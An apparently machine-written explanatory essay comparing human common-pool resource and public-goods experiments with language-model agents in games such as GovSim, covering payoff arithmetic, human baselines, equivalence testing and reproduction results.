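# Human common-pool resource experiments compared with the behaviour of language-model agents

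## Common-pool resources, public goods and the games that model them

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Examples are fish in a lake, timber in an open forest and water in an irrigation canal. A public good benefits all members of a group whether or not they paid for it, and one member's use does not reduce it; national defence and scientific knowledge are the usual examples. People manage both kinds of good with very mixed results. Researchers have studied why for decades by observing fishers and farmers at work and by having small groups of volunteers play for money in games that reproduce the same incentives.

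Since 2024, researchers have run games of this kind with language-model agents instead of human volunteers. In each round, a program prompts a language model with the game's rules and history, then carries out the model's reply as a move. An obvious question is whether these agents conserve a shared resource more or less than people would. Answering it requires a human baseline, which is a measured result from people playing the same or a similar game. It also requires interpreting moves according to the game, because a move of zero is complete restraint in one game and complete free-riding in another.

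### Why shared goods set the individual against the group

Most of this literature uses the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's definition of common-pool resources. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, placed them between public and private goods. As with public goods, it is difficult to keep people out, and as with private goods such as bread, one person's consumption leaves less for everyone else. The difficulty of keeping people out is a matter of degree. Patrols can keep people off a lake, for example, but they cost money, and Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, called exclusion from such resources non-trivial but not necessarily impossible.

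Many common-pool resources also regrow, so what users leave behind affects how much is available later. The sustainable harvest is the largest total catch that leaves the stock no smaller at the start of the next period. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, starts the season full, and doubles whatever survives the season. The sustainable harvest is then 50 tonnes. A catch of 60 tonnes would leave 40, which would grow back to only 80.

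With both common-pool resources and public goods, people bear only part of the consequences of their decisions. A fisher who takes one more fish keeps all of it but shares the depletion with everyone on the lake. A villager who spends a day clearing the canal gives up the whole day but gets only a fraction of the extra water. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, described the two cases as mirror images, since taking from a common pool harms the other players and contributing to a public good helps them. A real commons usually involves both problems. Faysse (2005) divided the problem of an unmanaged commons into underinvestment in creating or maintaining the resource and overuse of it afterwards. In an irrigation scheme, for example, each farmer would prefer that somebody else repaired the canal, and each would also prefer to take more water once it runs.

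The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of where this leads in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He pictured a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from the animal, so his gain is nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1 (a tenth, if there are ten herdsmen). He therefore adds the animal, and then another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way until the pasture fails. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". He did not think appeals to people's sense of responsibility would be enough. He recommended private property where owners can fence the resource and, where they cannot, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning measures such as taxes and legal prohibitions that a majority of the people affected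 accept.

Ostrom disputed Hardin's claim that the tragedy is inevitable, but not the herdsman's arithmetic behind it. She argued that field studies from all parts of the world had found local users who devised their own rules and kept a resource going for long periods, along principles she had drawn from the durable cases. Other commons had continued to deteriorate, so the tragedy does happen, but it is not the necessary result of many people using one resource. She traced the error to the assumption that users are norm-free maximisers of immediate gain who will not cooperate unless an outside authority forces them. She also had evidence that outside authorities could make things worse. When many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, the local users' rules lost their legal standing, and the governments lacked the money and staff to monitor the resources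 themselves. Resources that villagers had regulated became, in practice, open to anyone. On this view, Hardin described a commons without rules, and the more interesting question is when users manage to make them.

Field cases cannot easily settle that, because they differ in too many ways at once. Falk and colleagues argued for laboratory experiments because they thought it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of any single factor in field cases. In the laboratory, Ostrom started with a deliberately simple situation, with identical users and no institutions, to which an experimenter can add one rule at a time.

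### The linear public-goods game

Each of *n* players receives an endowment, decides how much of it to put into a common project, and keeps the rest. All decide at the same time. The payoff to a player is

payoff = endowment − own contribution + *m* × total contributions

where *m* is the marginal per-capita return: what each group member receives for every unit that anyone puts into the public good. The game is a dilemma when *m* lies between 1/*n* and 1. Below 1, a player gets back less than a unit for each unit given. Above 1/*n*, the group as a whole gets back more than a unit.

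In a public goods game, four players might each start with 20 points, and each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 points on each point, while the group receives 1.6 points in total.

- If all four give everything, the project holds 80 points and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32.
- If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 20.
- If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the project holds 60 points. The three contributors earn 24 each and the fourth earns 20 + 24 = 44.

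The fourth player is a free-rider, someone who benefits from others' contributions (or, with a common pool, from their restraint) and gives nothing. By free-riding, this player ends up with 12 more points than they would have by contributing, and the other three end up with 24 fewer points in total.

Keeping a point leaves a player with 0.6 points more than giving it, whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about their own points gives zero. All four giving zero is therefore the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The group optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff, is for all four to give everything, which yields 128 points in total compared with 80 at the equilibrium.

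Whether contributing benefits the group as a whole depends on both the group's size and the return to each member. At a return of 0.4, each point contributed produces only 0.8 points in total for a group of two, which is a net loss, but 4 points for a group of ten. If an experimenter compares people's contributions at one return with agents' contributions at another, any difference could come from the game as well as from the players.

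Experimenters usually repeat the game over several rounds, but perfectly selfish players who know which round is the last will still give nothing. In the last round, giving cannot earn a later reward. In the round before, they know that giving will not change what happens in the last, so they give nothing then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument does not apply without a known last round. Falk and colleagues noted that in infinitely repeated games even selfish players can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium. Whether the players know the number of rounds is therefore part of the game itself.

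### The appropriation game

For common-pool resources the matching game has players taking instead of giving. Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990), in *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*, set eight users in front of one resource. Ostrom suggested thinking of each user's endowment as working time, to divide between harvesting the resource and a factory job at a fixed wage. In the experiment the endowment was 10 tokens in some sessions and 25 in others. A token outside the resource earns a safe 5. The tokens that all users together put into the resource, *X* of them, produce 23*X* − 0.25*X*², and each user receives a share of this in proportion to their own tokens. For a user with endowment *e* who puts in *x* tokens,

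payoff = 5(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*)(23*X* − 0.25*X*²) = 5*e* + 18*x* − 0.25*xX*

Falk and colleagues restated these parameters, treating the 5 as a cost of harvesting rather than a forgone wage. This changes the constant term but does not affect any choice in the game.

In the last form of the payoff, a token in the resource earns 18 points more than a token in the factory, minus a quarter of a point for every token in the resource. Summed over all eight users, the surplus above the safe return is 18*X* − 0.25*X*². Its slope, 18 − 0.5*X*, reaches zero at *X* = 36, so the group optimum is 36 tokens, with a surplus of 324. That is 4.5 tokens each or, in whole tokens, 4 from four users and 5 from the other four.

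When the group's total is at its best level, 36 tokens, a selfish user still has a reason to add more. A user who goes from four tokens to five gains 7.75, while the other seven together lose 8. Hardin's herdsman faces the same incentive. If the other seven users' total is fixed at *Y*, a user who puts in *x* tokens has a surplus of *x*(18 − 0.25(*Y* + *x*)), which peaks at *x* = 36 − *Y*/2. If all eight choose alike, *Y* = 7*x*, so *x* = 36 − 3.5*x* and *x* = 8. This is the Nash equilibrium. Each user has a surplus of 16, and moving alone to seven tokens or to nine lowers it to 15.75. The group uses 64 tokens in all, and its surplus is 128, about 40% of the attainable 324.

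| Tokens per user | Total tokens | Group surplus over the safe return | Share of the maximum | Each user's payoff, 10-token endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (group optimum) | 36 | 324 | 100% | 90.5 |
| 8 (Nash equilibrium) | 64 | 128 | 40% | 66 |
| 9 | 72 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 10 (everything) | 80 | −160 | −49% | 30 |

The equilibrium does not depend on the endowment, so under this theory a user with 25 tokens should also put in only eight. But Ostrom (1998), in the conference draft of *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reported that people earned on average 37% of the maximum with 10 tokens and −3% with 25. A larger endowment makes larger losses possible. If eight users each put in all 25 tokens, each would end with −675, instead of the 125 they would have earned by putting everything in the factory.

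The number of users does matter, because with *n* of them the same derivation puts total harvesting at 72*n*/(*n* + 1) tokens. A sole owner puts in 36, the optimum, while two users put in 48 and still collect 89% of the maximum surplus. As the number of users grows, the total approaches 72, where a token earns the same in the resource as in the factory and no surplus remains. Economists call this surplus "rent" and its loss "rent dissipation". Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) described the older theory, in which users consider only the average return, ignore the costs they impose on one another, and so dissipate all of the rent. Eight users who each consider how their own harvest lowers their own return do somewhat better, though they act out of self-interest.

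Mistakes show up differently in the two games, which matters when comparing players. In the public-goods game the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so a player who errs or picks at random can only err towards generosity. In the appropriation game the selfish choice lies inside the range of possible harvests, so an error can look like either restraint or greed. The best harvest for a selfish user also depends on the other users, falling as they take more, whereas in the public-goods game contributing nothing is best whatever the others do.

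Both equilibria assume players who care only about their own earnings. Many people evidently do not. A conditional cooperator, for instance, gives more when others give more, usually somewhat less than they do. Falk and colleagues worked out what a concern for fairness would do to the appropriation game, using a model in which a player's utility is

own payoff − α × (average shortfall behind the others) − β × (average lead over the others)

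where the averages run over all the other players, and a player who is ahead of somebody has no shortfall towards that person. The weight α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and β is at least zero and less than 1. A selfish player has both weights at zero. If everyone in the group has some β above zero, equilibria with less harvesting than 64 tokens appear. But a single selfish member is enough to remove every such equilibrium in which all players harvest equally. Unequal ones can survive; in a group of eight they need at least five members who are not selfish and who mind being ahead rather strongly. Falk and colleagues supposed, optimistically as they thought, that a quarter of people are selfish. A random group of eight then has about a 10% chance of containing no selfish member at all. So the bare game can end near the selfish prediction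 even when most of the players are fair-minded.

### How a language-model agent plays

A language model takes in and produces text, so a separate program has to run the game. At the start of a round, the program assembles a prompt for each agent with the rules, including the payoff formula in words or symbols, and often a role, such as a fisher in a village. The prompt may also state a goal, for example to earn as many points as possible. Including this goal can matter a good deal, because it partly specifies the selfish player that the theory assumes.

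The prompt must also include a record of earlier rounds, because a model retains nothing between calls. The researcher chooses whether this record is the full history, the last few rounds, or a summary the model wrote earlier. Suppose that in round three of the four-player game above, an agent gave 10 points and the others gave 20, 15 and 0. The prompt for round four would then list those contributions, the total of 45, and the agent's earnings of 20 − 10 + 0.4 × 45 = 28. If it also listed everyone's earnings, it would show that the player who gave nothing made 38. An agent given only the group total could not identify that player.

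The model then replies, usually with some reasoning and a number in the prescribed format. The program extracts this number, called the parsed move, checks that it is legal, and holds it until every agent has answered, so the moves are effectively simultaneous. It then computes the payoffs, updates the records and starts the next round. In a game with a regrowing stock, it also subtracts the catch and applies the growth rule, and the run ends early if the stock collapses. Researchers repeat the game many times and report the survival rate, which is the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the final period.

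Sometimes a model's reply contains no usable number or asks for more than the endowment. The program may prompt the model again, reduce the number to the allowed maximum, or enter a default. A default of zero counts as free-riding in the public-goods game and as perfect restraint in the appropriation game, so it can make a model that often gives invalid replies look less or more cooperative than it is.

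Many experiments use single-model groups, in which every player is a copy of the same model. The copies keep separate records, and most researchers sample the model's output with some randomness, so eight copies may make different moves. They are still far more alike than eight strangers in a laboratory. Falk and colleagues calculated their 10% chance for a group drawn from a mixed population, where one selfish member can lead the others to act selfishly. Eight copies of one model with the same instructions are more likely to be all selfish or all unselfish. Such a group can settle at either extreme, and we learn little from it about how the model would fare among players unlike itself.

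## What makes human play a fair baseline for agents

Studies judge language-model agents against three standards. Some put people and agents in the same experimental setup. Others run only agents and compare them with previously published human results. The rest compare agents with the game's theoretical optimum and use no human data, so they can show that agents ruin a lake but not that agents manage it worse than people do.

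### Three kinds of comparison

Few researchers have tested people and agents in the same environment. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compares them in Commons Harvest, a computer game in which players collect apples from six trees. How fast apples regrow depends on how many remain on the tree, and a player who takes the last apple destroys the tree. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents played the same nine scenarios in the same order, each with random losses of apples and a bot that picked without restraint. The people left more apples and more trees. But the conditions differed between the two groups. People watched a screen, pressed keys and, in the sessions with communication, exchanged ten-second voice messages. A program turned each agent's view into a text description, and after every scenario the agent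 answered 20 questions meant to extract lessons for the next one.

The second approach is cheaper because it reuses published human results, so there are no new participants to pay. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, built SILICA, a set of five games, each with a published human result as its benchmark. Its public-goods game has the same payoffs as the four-player example in the previous section and runs for ten rounds. The human benchmarks for this game are contributions of 50% of the endowment in the first round and 15% in the last. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, followed their human source more closely by giving ten models the original instructions from an experiment in Northeast India, with a short opening and closing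 sentence added.

The best-known simulation of a commons with agents, GovSim, uses no human data. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Agents share a resource such as a lake for up to 12 months, and the main outcomes are whether the stock survives and how much of the attainable catch the agents take. Piatti and colleagues state that success in their task is "not relative to human annotators" but based on a game-theoretic scenario. Later simulations use similar benchmarks. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) calculates the sustainable harvest, which is 60 dollars from a full pool of 120 that doubles each round. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) scales the group's welfare from 0 for the worst possible choices to 1 for the best. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*,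 Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) placed 41 models between the group optimum and the Nash equilibrium, and mentioned human results only as background.

People can also do badly by these measures. In the appropriation game with 25 tokens, people earned slightly less on average than the safe return, so they would have failed a benchmark based only on the optimum.

### What the inference from people to agents assumes

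Suppose that a group of people sustains a resource and a group of agents does not. It is tempting to conclude that agents are less sustainable than people, but this follows only if several other things are true:

1. The people and the agents played under the same rules.
2. They had the same information and the same horizon, meaning the same number of rounds ahead and the same knowledge of when the game would end.
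3. They played for comparable stakes.
4. The people were a suitable sample for the claim.
5. The researchers measured the same outcome in both groups.

Games with the same name can have different rules. In the common-pool game of Kumar and colleagues, ten players each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Each keeps what they take and receives a tenth of three times whatever is left. Since ten players taking 10 tokens each would empty the pool exactly, the payoff can be rewritten in terms of the tokens a player leaves behind:

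payoff = 10 − own tokens left + 0.3 × total tokens left

This game is the linear public-goods game with an endowment of 10 and a marginal per-capita return of 0.3. The group does best when everyone takes nothing, but in the appropriation game harvesting nothing wastes the resource. An average human harvest from the appropriation game therefore cannot serve as a baseline here, although both are common-pool games.

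Small differences in information can also matter. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six agents must jointly contribute 120 by the end of the game. The base prompt states that this is an average of 2 per player per round and that contributing 2 every round leaves a player with 20. It also describes the situation as a "collective-risk social dilemma". Other versions of the prompt leave out the arithmetic or the name. If human players had to work out the equal share themselves, agents that contribute exactly 2 might look better coordinated than people when they are only following the hint. Piatti and colleagues found that such hints can have large effects. In GovSim, adding one sentence with the sustainable limit lengthened survival by about four months on average. Bin Tareaf also gave agents a memory window of five by default, whereas experimenters can't make human participants forget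 the earlier rounds of a ten-round game.

The horizon is easy to get wrong because it may depend on a single sentence in the instructions. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people defect more in the final round. If people know that round ten is the last and agents do not, agents may contribute more in that round only because they have no reason to treat it differently. Some agent experiments have just one round. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), each model decides once how many of up to 30 tokens to extract, with no history or feedback. Human averages from repeated play are a poor baseline for such a choice because they include people's reactions to one another. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ran a version of Commons Harvest that was four times as long, with slower regrowth, but only with people, because the agents had already exhausted the resource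 in the short version. There are therefore no agent results to compare directly with the people's success in the longer version.

Polachek and colleagues used models to repeat an experiment in which 916 people played the ultimatum game for real money. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, human proposers offered a smaller share of it. The models only read the sums in a prompt, and just one of the ten steadily lowered the share it offered as the sum rose. Money received beforehand had no significant effect on people's offers, but most models offered less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees to start with. Because the game involves bargaining rather than harvesting, this experiment cannot tell us how stakes would change play in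 a commons, but it gives good reason to doubt that an amount named in a prompt works like money. One way to make the two conditions more alike would be to have people play for hypothetical points.

The choice of human sample can also change the baseline. *Ode to the sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2014) compared Brazilian fishers who work in teams at sea with others nearby who fish a lake, and found that the sea fishers contributed more in a public-goods game. In Chile, Gelcich, Guzman and colleagues (2013) recruited two groups of fishers for *Exploring External Validity of Common Pool Resource Experiments*. Some came from unions that help manage their own fishing grounds, and others fish only in open-access waters and barely cooperate. Either group could serve as the human baseline, but a study of whether agents could advise a fishing union should probably use the union members, and a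 claim about people in general needs a much broader sample than either.

The agents are also a sample, so a group that all runs on one model can show how that model behaves under the instructions it was given, but is little evidence about language-model agents in general.

Finally, how players compare can depend on the outcome measure. In GovSim, Claude-3 Opus had a higher survival rate than GPT-4-turbo (46.7% against 40%) but took a smaller share of the attainable catch (49% against 52%). Each model played five runs in each of three scenarios, so the gap in survival is one run out of 15. In Commons Harvest, people left more apples and trees than agents did, but equality and the time between meals were similar for both.

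Any of these mismatches can also make the agents look better than they should. If a prompt includes the fair share or doesn't mention the last round, the agents may seem more restrained than people only because their instructions were different.

### When two results count as the same

If a study meets all these conditions and the human and agent averages are close, researchers still need a way to decide whether they are close enough. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it only checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. Data from a few runs usually cannot, so if researchers counted a non-significant result as a match, small and noisy experiments would be the most likely to produce one.

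Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the results differ unless the data show that they agree. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would still count as agreement. The results count as agreeing only if the whole confidence interval of the difference lies inside that margin. Bin Tareaf used a 90% interval, which is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One test is used to rule out a mean too far below the human value, and the other to rule out a mean too far above it.

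For public-goods contributions, the margin was a tenth of the endowment, or 2 points out of 20. The human anchor for the first round is 10 points, so the interval for a model's mean must lie between 8 and 12. Llama-3.1-8B gave 11 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across 30 runs. Its interval runs from about 10.4 to 11.6, so it passes, even though its small difference from 10 would be significant in an ordinary test. With only three runs and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from 7.6 to 14.4. The difference from 10 would then not be significant, but the model would rightly fail the equivalence test because there would be too little evidence of agreement.

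The verdict depends on the margin, so a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could make almost any model pass. Bin Tareaf publicly deposited the margins about three hours before the first run, but the choice still matters. Qwen2.5-7B gave 8 points, at the edge of the permitted range, and both it and Llama-3.1-8B would have failed with a margin of 1.5 points. The test also treats the human anchor as an exact number, although "near half the endowment" is an uncertain estimate.

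Groups can contribute the same amount on average even when their members behave differently. For example, two groups of four might play the public-goods game with 20 points each and a return of 0.4. In one group, everyone gives 10 points. In the other, two players give everything and two give nothing. Both groups contribute 40 points, or 50% of the endowment. Everyone in the equal group earns 26, whereas in the divided group the contributors earn 16 and the free-riders 36. Those contributors have a reason to give less next time, and probably will if they are conditional cooperators. To capture such differences in another of SILICA's games, Bin Tareaf compared the full distribution of choices, measuring how far the agents' choices would have to shift to reproduce the human histogram.

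A model can also match human play in one round and diverge from it over time. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half its endowment in the first round, matching the human anchor. It was still contributing half in round ten, when the human anchor had fallen to 15%. Most of the models in SILICA passed in the first round, but none did in the last.

Matching the human average is only weak evidence that an agent decides the way people do. Bin Tareaf tested the Roth–Erev learner, a simple algorithm from 1995 that adjusts its choices according to what they have earned. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 42% of rounds, within the range of 20% to 50% reported for people.

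### How human figures change in citation

A published human value is useful only alongside its unit and the game it came from. In their common-pool section, Kumar and colleagues write that people extract 40–60% of the socially optimal level, citing Ostrom (1990) and Cardenas (2003). But in the same paragraph they give the social optimum of their own game as zero extraction, so applying that percentage to their game would always give zero.

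The range might have meant a share of the maximum extraction, which would be 4 to 6 tokens each in their game, or a share of the best possible earnings, which could come from many different harvests. Kumar and colleagues also give 40–60% of the endowment as the usual early contribution in public-goods games, so the range may have been taken from those games by mistake, though this is only a guess. In each case, the range cannot serve as a human baseline until someone traces it to an experiment with known payoffs. Even a correctly copied figure would need to be reported with the experiment's design, since people's earnings in the appropriation game depended heavily on the endowment.

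Kumar and colleagues make a related mistake in the paper's next game, where they credit Fehr and Gächter (2000) with showing that sanctions reduce extraction by 30–60%. That experiment was a public-goods game, in which people contribute rather than extract. These mistakes would affect any comparison of agents with the human figures in the paper, but not its main analysis, which measures distance from the optimum and uses no human data.

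Even careful authors make copying mistakes. Bin Tareaf reports finding two miscopied values in one of the human distributions and correcting them before calculating any distances. Listing the source of every human value, as SILICA does, at least makes it possible to find such errors.

### Does laboratory play predict the use of real resources?

Human experiments are a good standard for conservation only if behaviour in them reflects how people use real resources, and two field studies suggest that it does. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied Brazilian fishers whose main and often only income came from open-access fishing grounds. They measured each fisher's cooperativeness with a public-goods experiment and also measured impatience. The fishers who were more cooperative and more patient in the experiments exploited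 the real fishing grounds less. Each trait was separately related to conservation, which makes sense because overfishing reduces both other people's catch and one's own future catch.

Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, ran experiments with members of 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia to find each group's share of conditional cooperators, and compared it with the state of the group's forest. Groups with a larger share managed their forests more successfully. Survey answers suggested that this was partly because conditional cooperators used costly monitoring to make others cooperate. A game without monitoring would capture their willingness to cooperate but leave out one of the main ways they act on it. Rustagi's later study, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*,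 found that forests did best where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values, and that neither was enough alone.

There is also evidence that laboratory behaviour does not always carry over to the field. *From the lab to the field* describes an experiment at a private fishing facility, where groups of recreational fishers earned more if their members caught fewer fish. The incentives resembled those of a public-goods game, but the researchers found no evidence of cooperation. They used additional treatments to rule out participant type and the laboratory setting as explanations. They traced the difference to the activity itself, so people who hold back when dividing tokens may still find it hard to stop fishing.

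The Brazilian and Ethiopian results support using games to rank people or groups, since those who cooperate more in the game tend to conserve more outside it. They do not show how much real conservation a given difference in game contributions corresponds to. If agents contribute 60% in a game where people contribute 50%, we cannot infer that they would leave more fish in a real lake.

For agents, we need separate evidence that even their ranking in games carries over to other tasks. Kumar and colleagues had the models from their games work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports under a shared budget. Models that made more effort in the coordination game wrote more accurate reports. This is some evidence that play in games carries over, but the researchers measured the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports, not how sparingly the teams used the shared budget.

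## Harvesting a shared stock that regrows

In the appropriation game, the resource is equally productive at the start of every round, however heavily people used it the round before. But with fish stocks, forests and pastures, what users leave now determines how much there will be next time. This gives even a selfish user a reason to hold back, but small excesses can add up to a collapse. Most experiments with language-model agents on this problem use GovSim, whose fishery is simple enough to work through by hand.

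### How a lake empties

Five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, the program carries out all five catches at once, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The game lasts 12 months. Piatti and colleagues also built two scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river.

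The sustainable harvest from a full lake is 50 tons, or 10 tons per fisher. The table shows what happens if the fishers keep to a fixed catch.

| Catch per month | Stock at the start of each month (tons) | Lake empty in | Average total catch per fisher (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons each | 100, 100, 100 and so on | never | 120 |
| 11 for one fisher, 10 for the others | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 | month 6 | 59 |
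| 11 tons each | 100, 90, 70, 30 | month 4 | 39 |
| 12 tons each | 100, 80, 40 | month 3 | 32 |
| 20 tons each | 100 | month 1 | 20 |

If one fisher takes one extra ton a month, the lake is empty in half a year. Each month the extra ton adds to the shortfall from a full lake, and the total then doubles, so the shortfall grows to 2, 6, 14, 30 and then 62 tons.

A group that notices overfishing in time can restore the stock. If the fishers take 60 tons in the first month, the remaining 40 double to only 80, but a catch of 30 in the second month leaves 50, which doubles to 100. The group took 10 tons too many in the first month and had to take 20 fewer in the second. Each excess ton reduces the group's catch the following month by two tons, or 0.4 tons per fisher if they share the reduction equally. A fisher who takes an extra ton gains 1 ton and later loses 0.4. The linear public-goods game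 with a marginal per-capita return of 0.4 has the same incentives, except that leaving more than 50 tons in a full lake is a waste, since the stock can't grow beyond 100.

Overfishing can hurt even a selfish fisher if the group does not let the stock recover afterwards. Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons in the first month, and from then on the group catches half of whatever is there. The stock stays at 80 tons, and everyone catches eight tons a month instead of ten. The fisher who took 20 gains 10 tons in the first month but loses 22 over the remaining 11. The same move would pay off near the end of the game, and if everyone knows which month is the last, a selfish fisher has no reason to leave any fish in that month.

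Fishers' catches also depend on what they expect the others to take. A fisher who expects the other four to take 20 tons each has little reason to leave the last 20, because they would take whatever grew back. An agent that takes its whole share of the fish in the first month may therefore be greedy, bad at arithmetic or pessimistic about the others, and we cannot tell which from its catch alone.

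### Human overuse without communication

People who cannot talk to each other greatly overuse the resource in the appropriation game. In the experiments of Walker, Gardner and Ostrom, groups earned on average 37% of the maximum surplus when each person had 10 tokens and −3% when each had 25. These earnings imply approximate harvests. A group that used the same total every round would earn 37% of the surplus at about 65 tokens, close to the Nash equilibrium of 64, and −3% at about 73. The group optimum is 36, so on this estimate people used roughly twice as much as they should have. The true average harvests may be somewhat lower, because a group whose total varies from round to round earns less than a steady group with the same average.

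We cannot infer from these results whether people would empty GovSim's lake. The resource in the appropriation game cannot collapse, so the game has no survival rate, and overuse in one round does not reduce what is available in the next. With a stock that regrows, people would have another reason for restraint, but their mistakes would also accumulate.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies in which uncertainty about the size of the resource and differences among the participants increased over-extraction. In GovSim, all the agents have the same role and know the exact size of the stock and how it grows. People with the same information would probably do better than people harvesting a resource of uncertain size, so results from the latter would be too easy a standard for GovSim's agents.

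### GovSim's first results

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in groups of five agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. They wrote the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards cooperation or greed. After each harvest, the agents saw what everyone had taken and could discuss it, but they made the first harvest before any discussion.

The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Qwen-110B did so in three runs and GPT-4 in one. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never lasted the full 12 months in any scenario, with average survival times of 1.0 to 1.8 months.

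Every run with four of these models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude-3 Haiku) ended in the first month. The five agents in each run took 20 units each on average, which used up the whole stock at once. This was a poor result even for a selfish agent, since each could have had 120. The agents usually didn't fight over the stock. Those running on Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku divided it quite evenly, with both models scoring above 90 out of 100 for equality.

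Overall, the models did better in the fishery than with the pasture or the river, although the four that ended every run in the first month did equally badly in all three. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery may be easier because fishers only have to think about one quantity, the fish, whereas shepherds must work out how the number of sheep affects the grass. The three scenarios are mathematically identical, so a model that had worked out the dynamics should have done equally well in all of them.

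Even successful groups could be disrupted by a selfish newcomer. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others, and it had not seen the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent from 66 to about 35. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others explained the limit. But one extra ton a month is enough to ruin the lake, so a group has little time to persuade a newcomer to take less.

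These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024. The results showed that a language model could discuss sustainable fishing fluently and still fish out a lake in a month. Whether later models also do so depends a good deal on the version of the game.

### Reproductions with other models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs for each model. The models tested in 2024 succeeded or failed as they had before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted all 12 months in every run. This is consistent with GPT-4o's earlier score of 53.3% because that score also includes the two harder scenarios.

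Among the models that Curvo and colleagues added, the stock always lasted the full year with DeepSeek-V3 and always collapsed in the first month with GPT-4o-mini. Each GPT-4o-mini agent took exactly 20 tons, so the agents split the entire stock equally when they should have split only the sustainable harvest.

GPT-4o's agents fished too little. They kept the lake healthy but caught only about 71 tons each over the year, or six a month, when they could have caught ten a month. GPT-4-turbo's agents caught the full 120. The two models manage the fishery equally well if we judge only by survival, but GPT-4o's agents left about 40% of the available catch in the lake for no benefit. Both agents and people can conserve more than necessary, so conserving more doesn't always mean managing better.

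Changing the story had a surprisingly large effect. Curvo and colleagues built a scenario, mathematically equivalent to the fishery, in which housemates have to remove accumulating trash before the house becomes unlivable. Of the 11 models tested in both scenarios, three lasted the full 12 months in every run of the fishery, but eight did so in the trash scenario. Some agents discussed taking turns with the trash, which they never did with the fish. If these models had failed in the fishery purely because they could not follow the dynamics, they should have failed with the trash too. Translating the fishery's instructions into Japanese made little difference. GPT-4o lasted 11 months instead of 12, and DeepSeek-V3 still lasted the full year.

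Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group, which gives some idea of how a careful model fares among careless ones.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | all | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | one in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | none | 3.7 |

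In groups where careful agents were a majority, the GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month, then cut back once the others proposed a limit. If one of these groups had several GPT-4o-mini agents, the first harvest had often done too much damage by then.

The last row is harder to explain, because GPT-4-turbo did perfectly well on its own. The agents may have kept to the usual catch of 10 tons each after one of them had taken more. If four agents take 10 tons and one takes 20, the lake starts the second month at 80. If everyone then takes 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 60 and then 20, and the lake is empty in the fourth month, which is close to the observed average. A catch of 10 tons each is sustainable only from a full lake. The DeepSeek-V3 agents seem to have understood this, since Curvo and colleagues describe strong agents reducing their catch below the usual level where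 that was necessary to sustain the lake.

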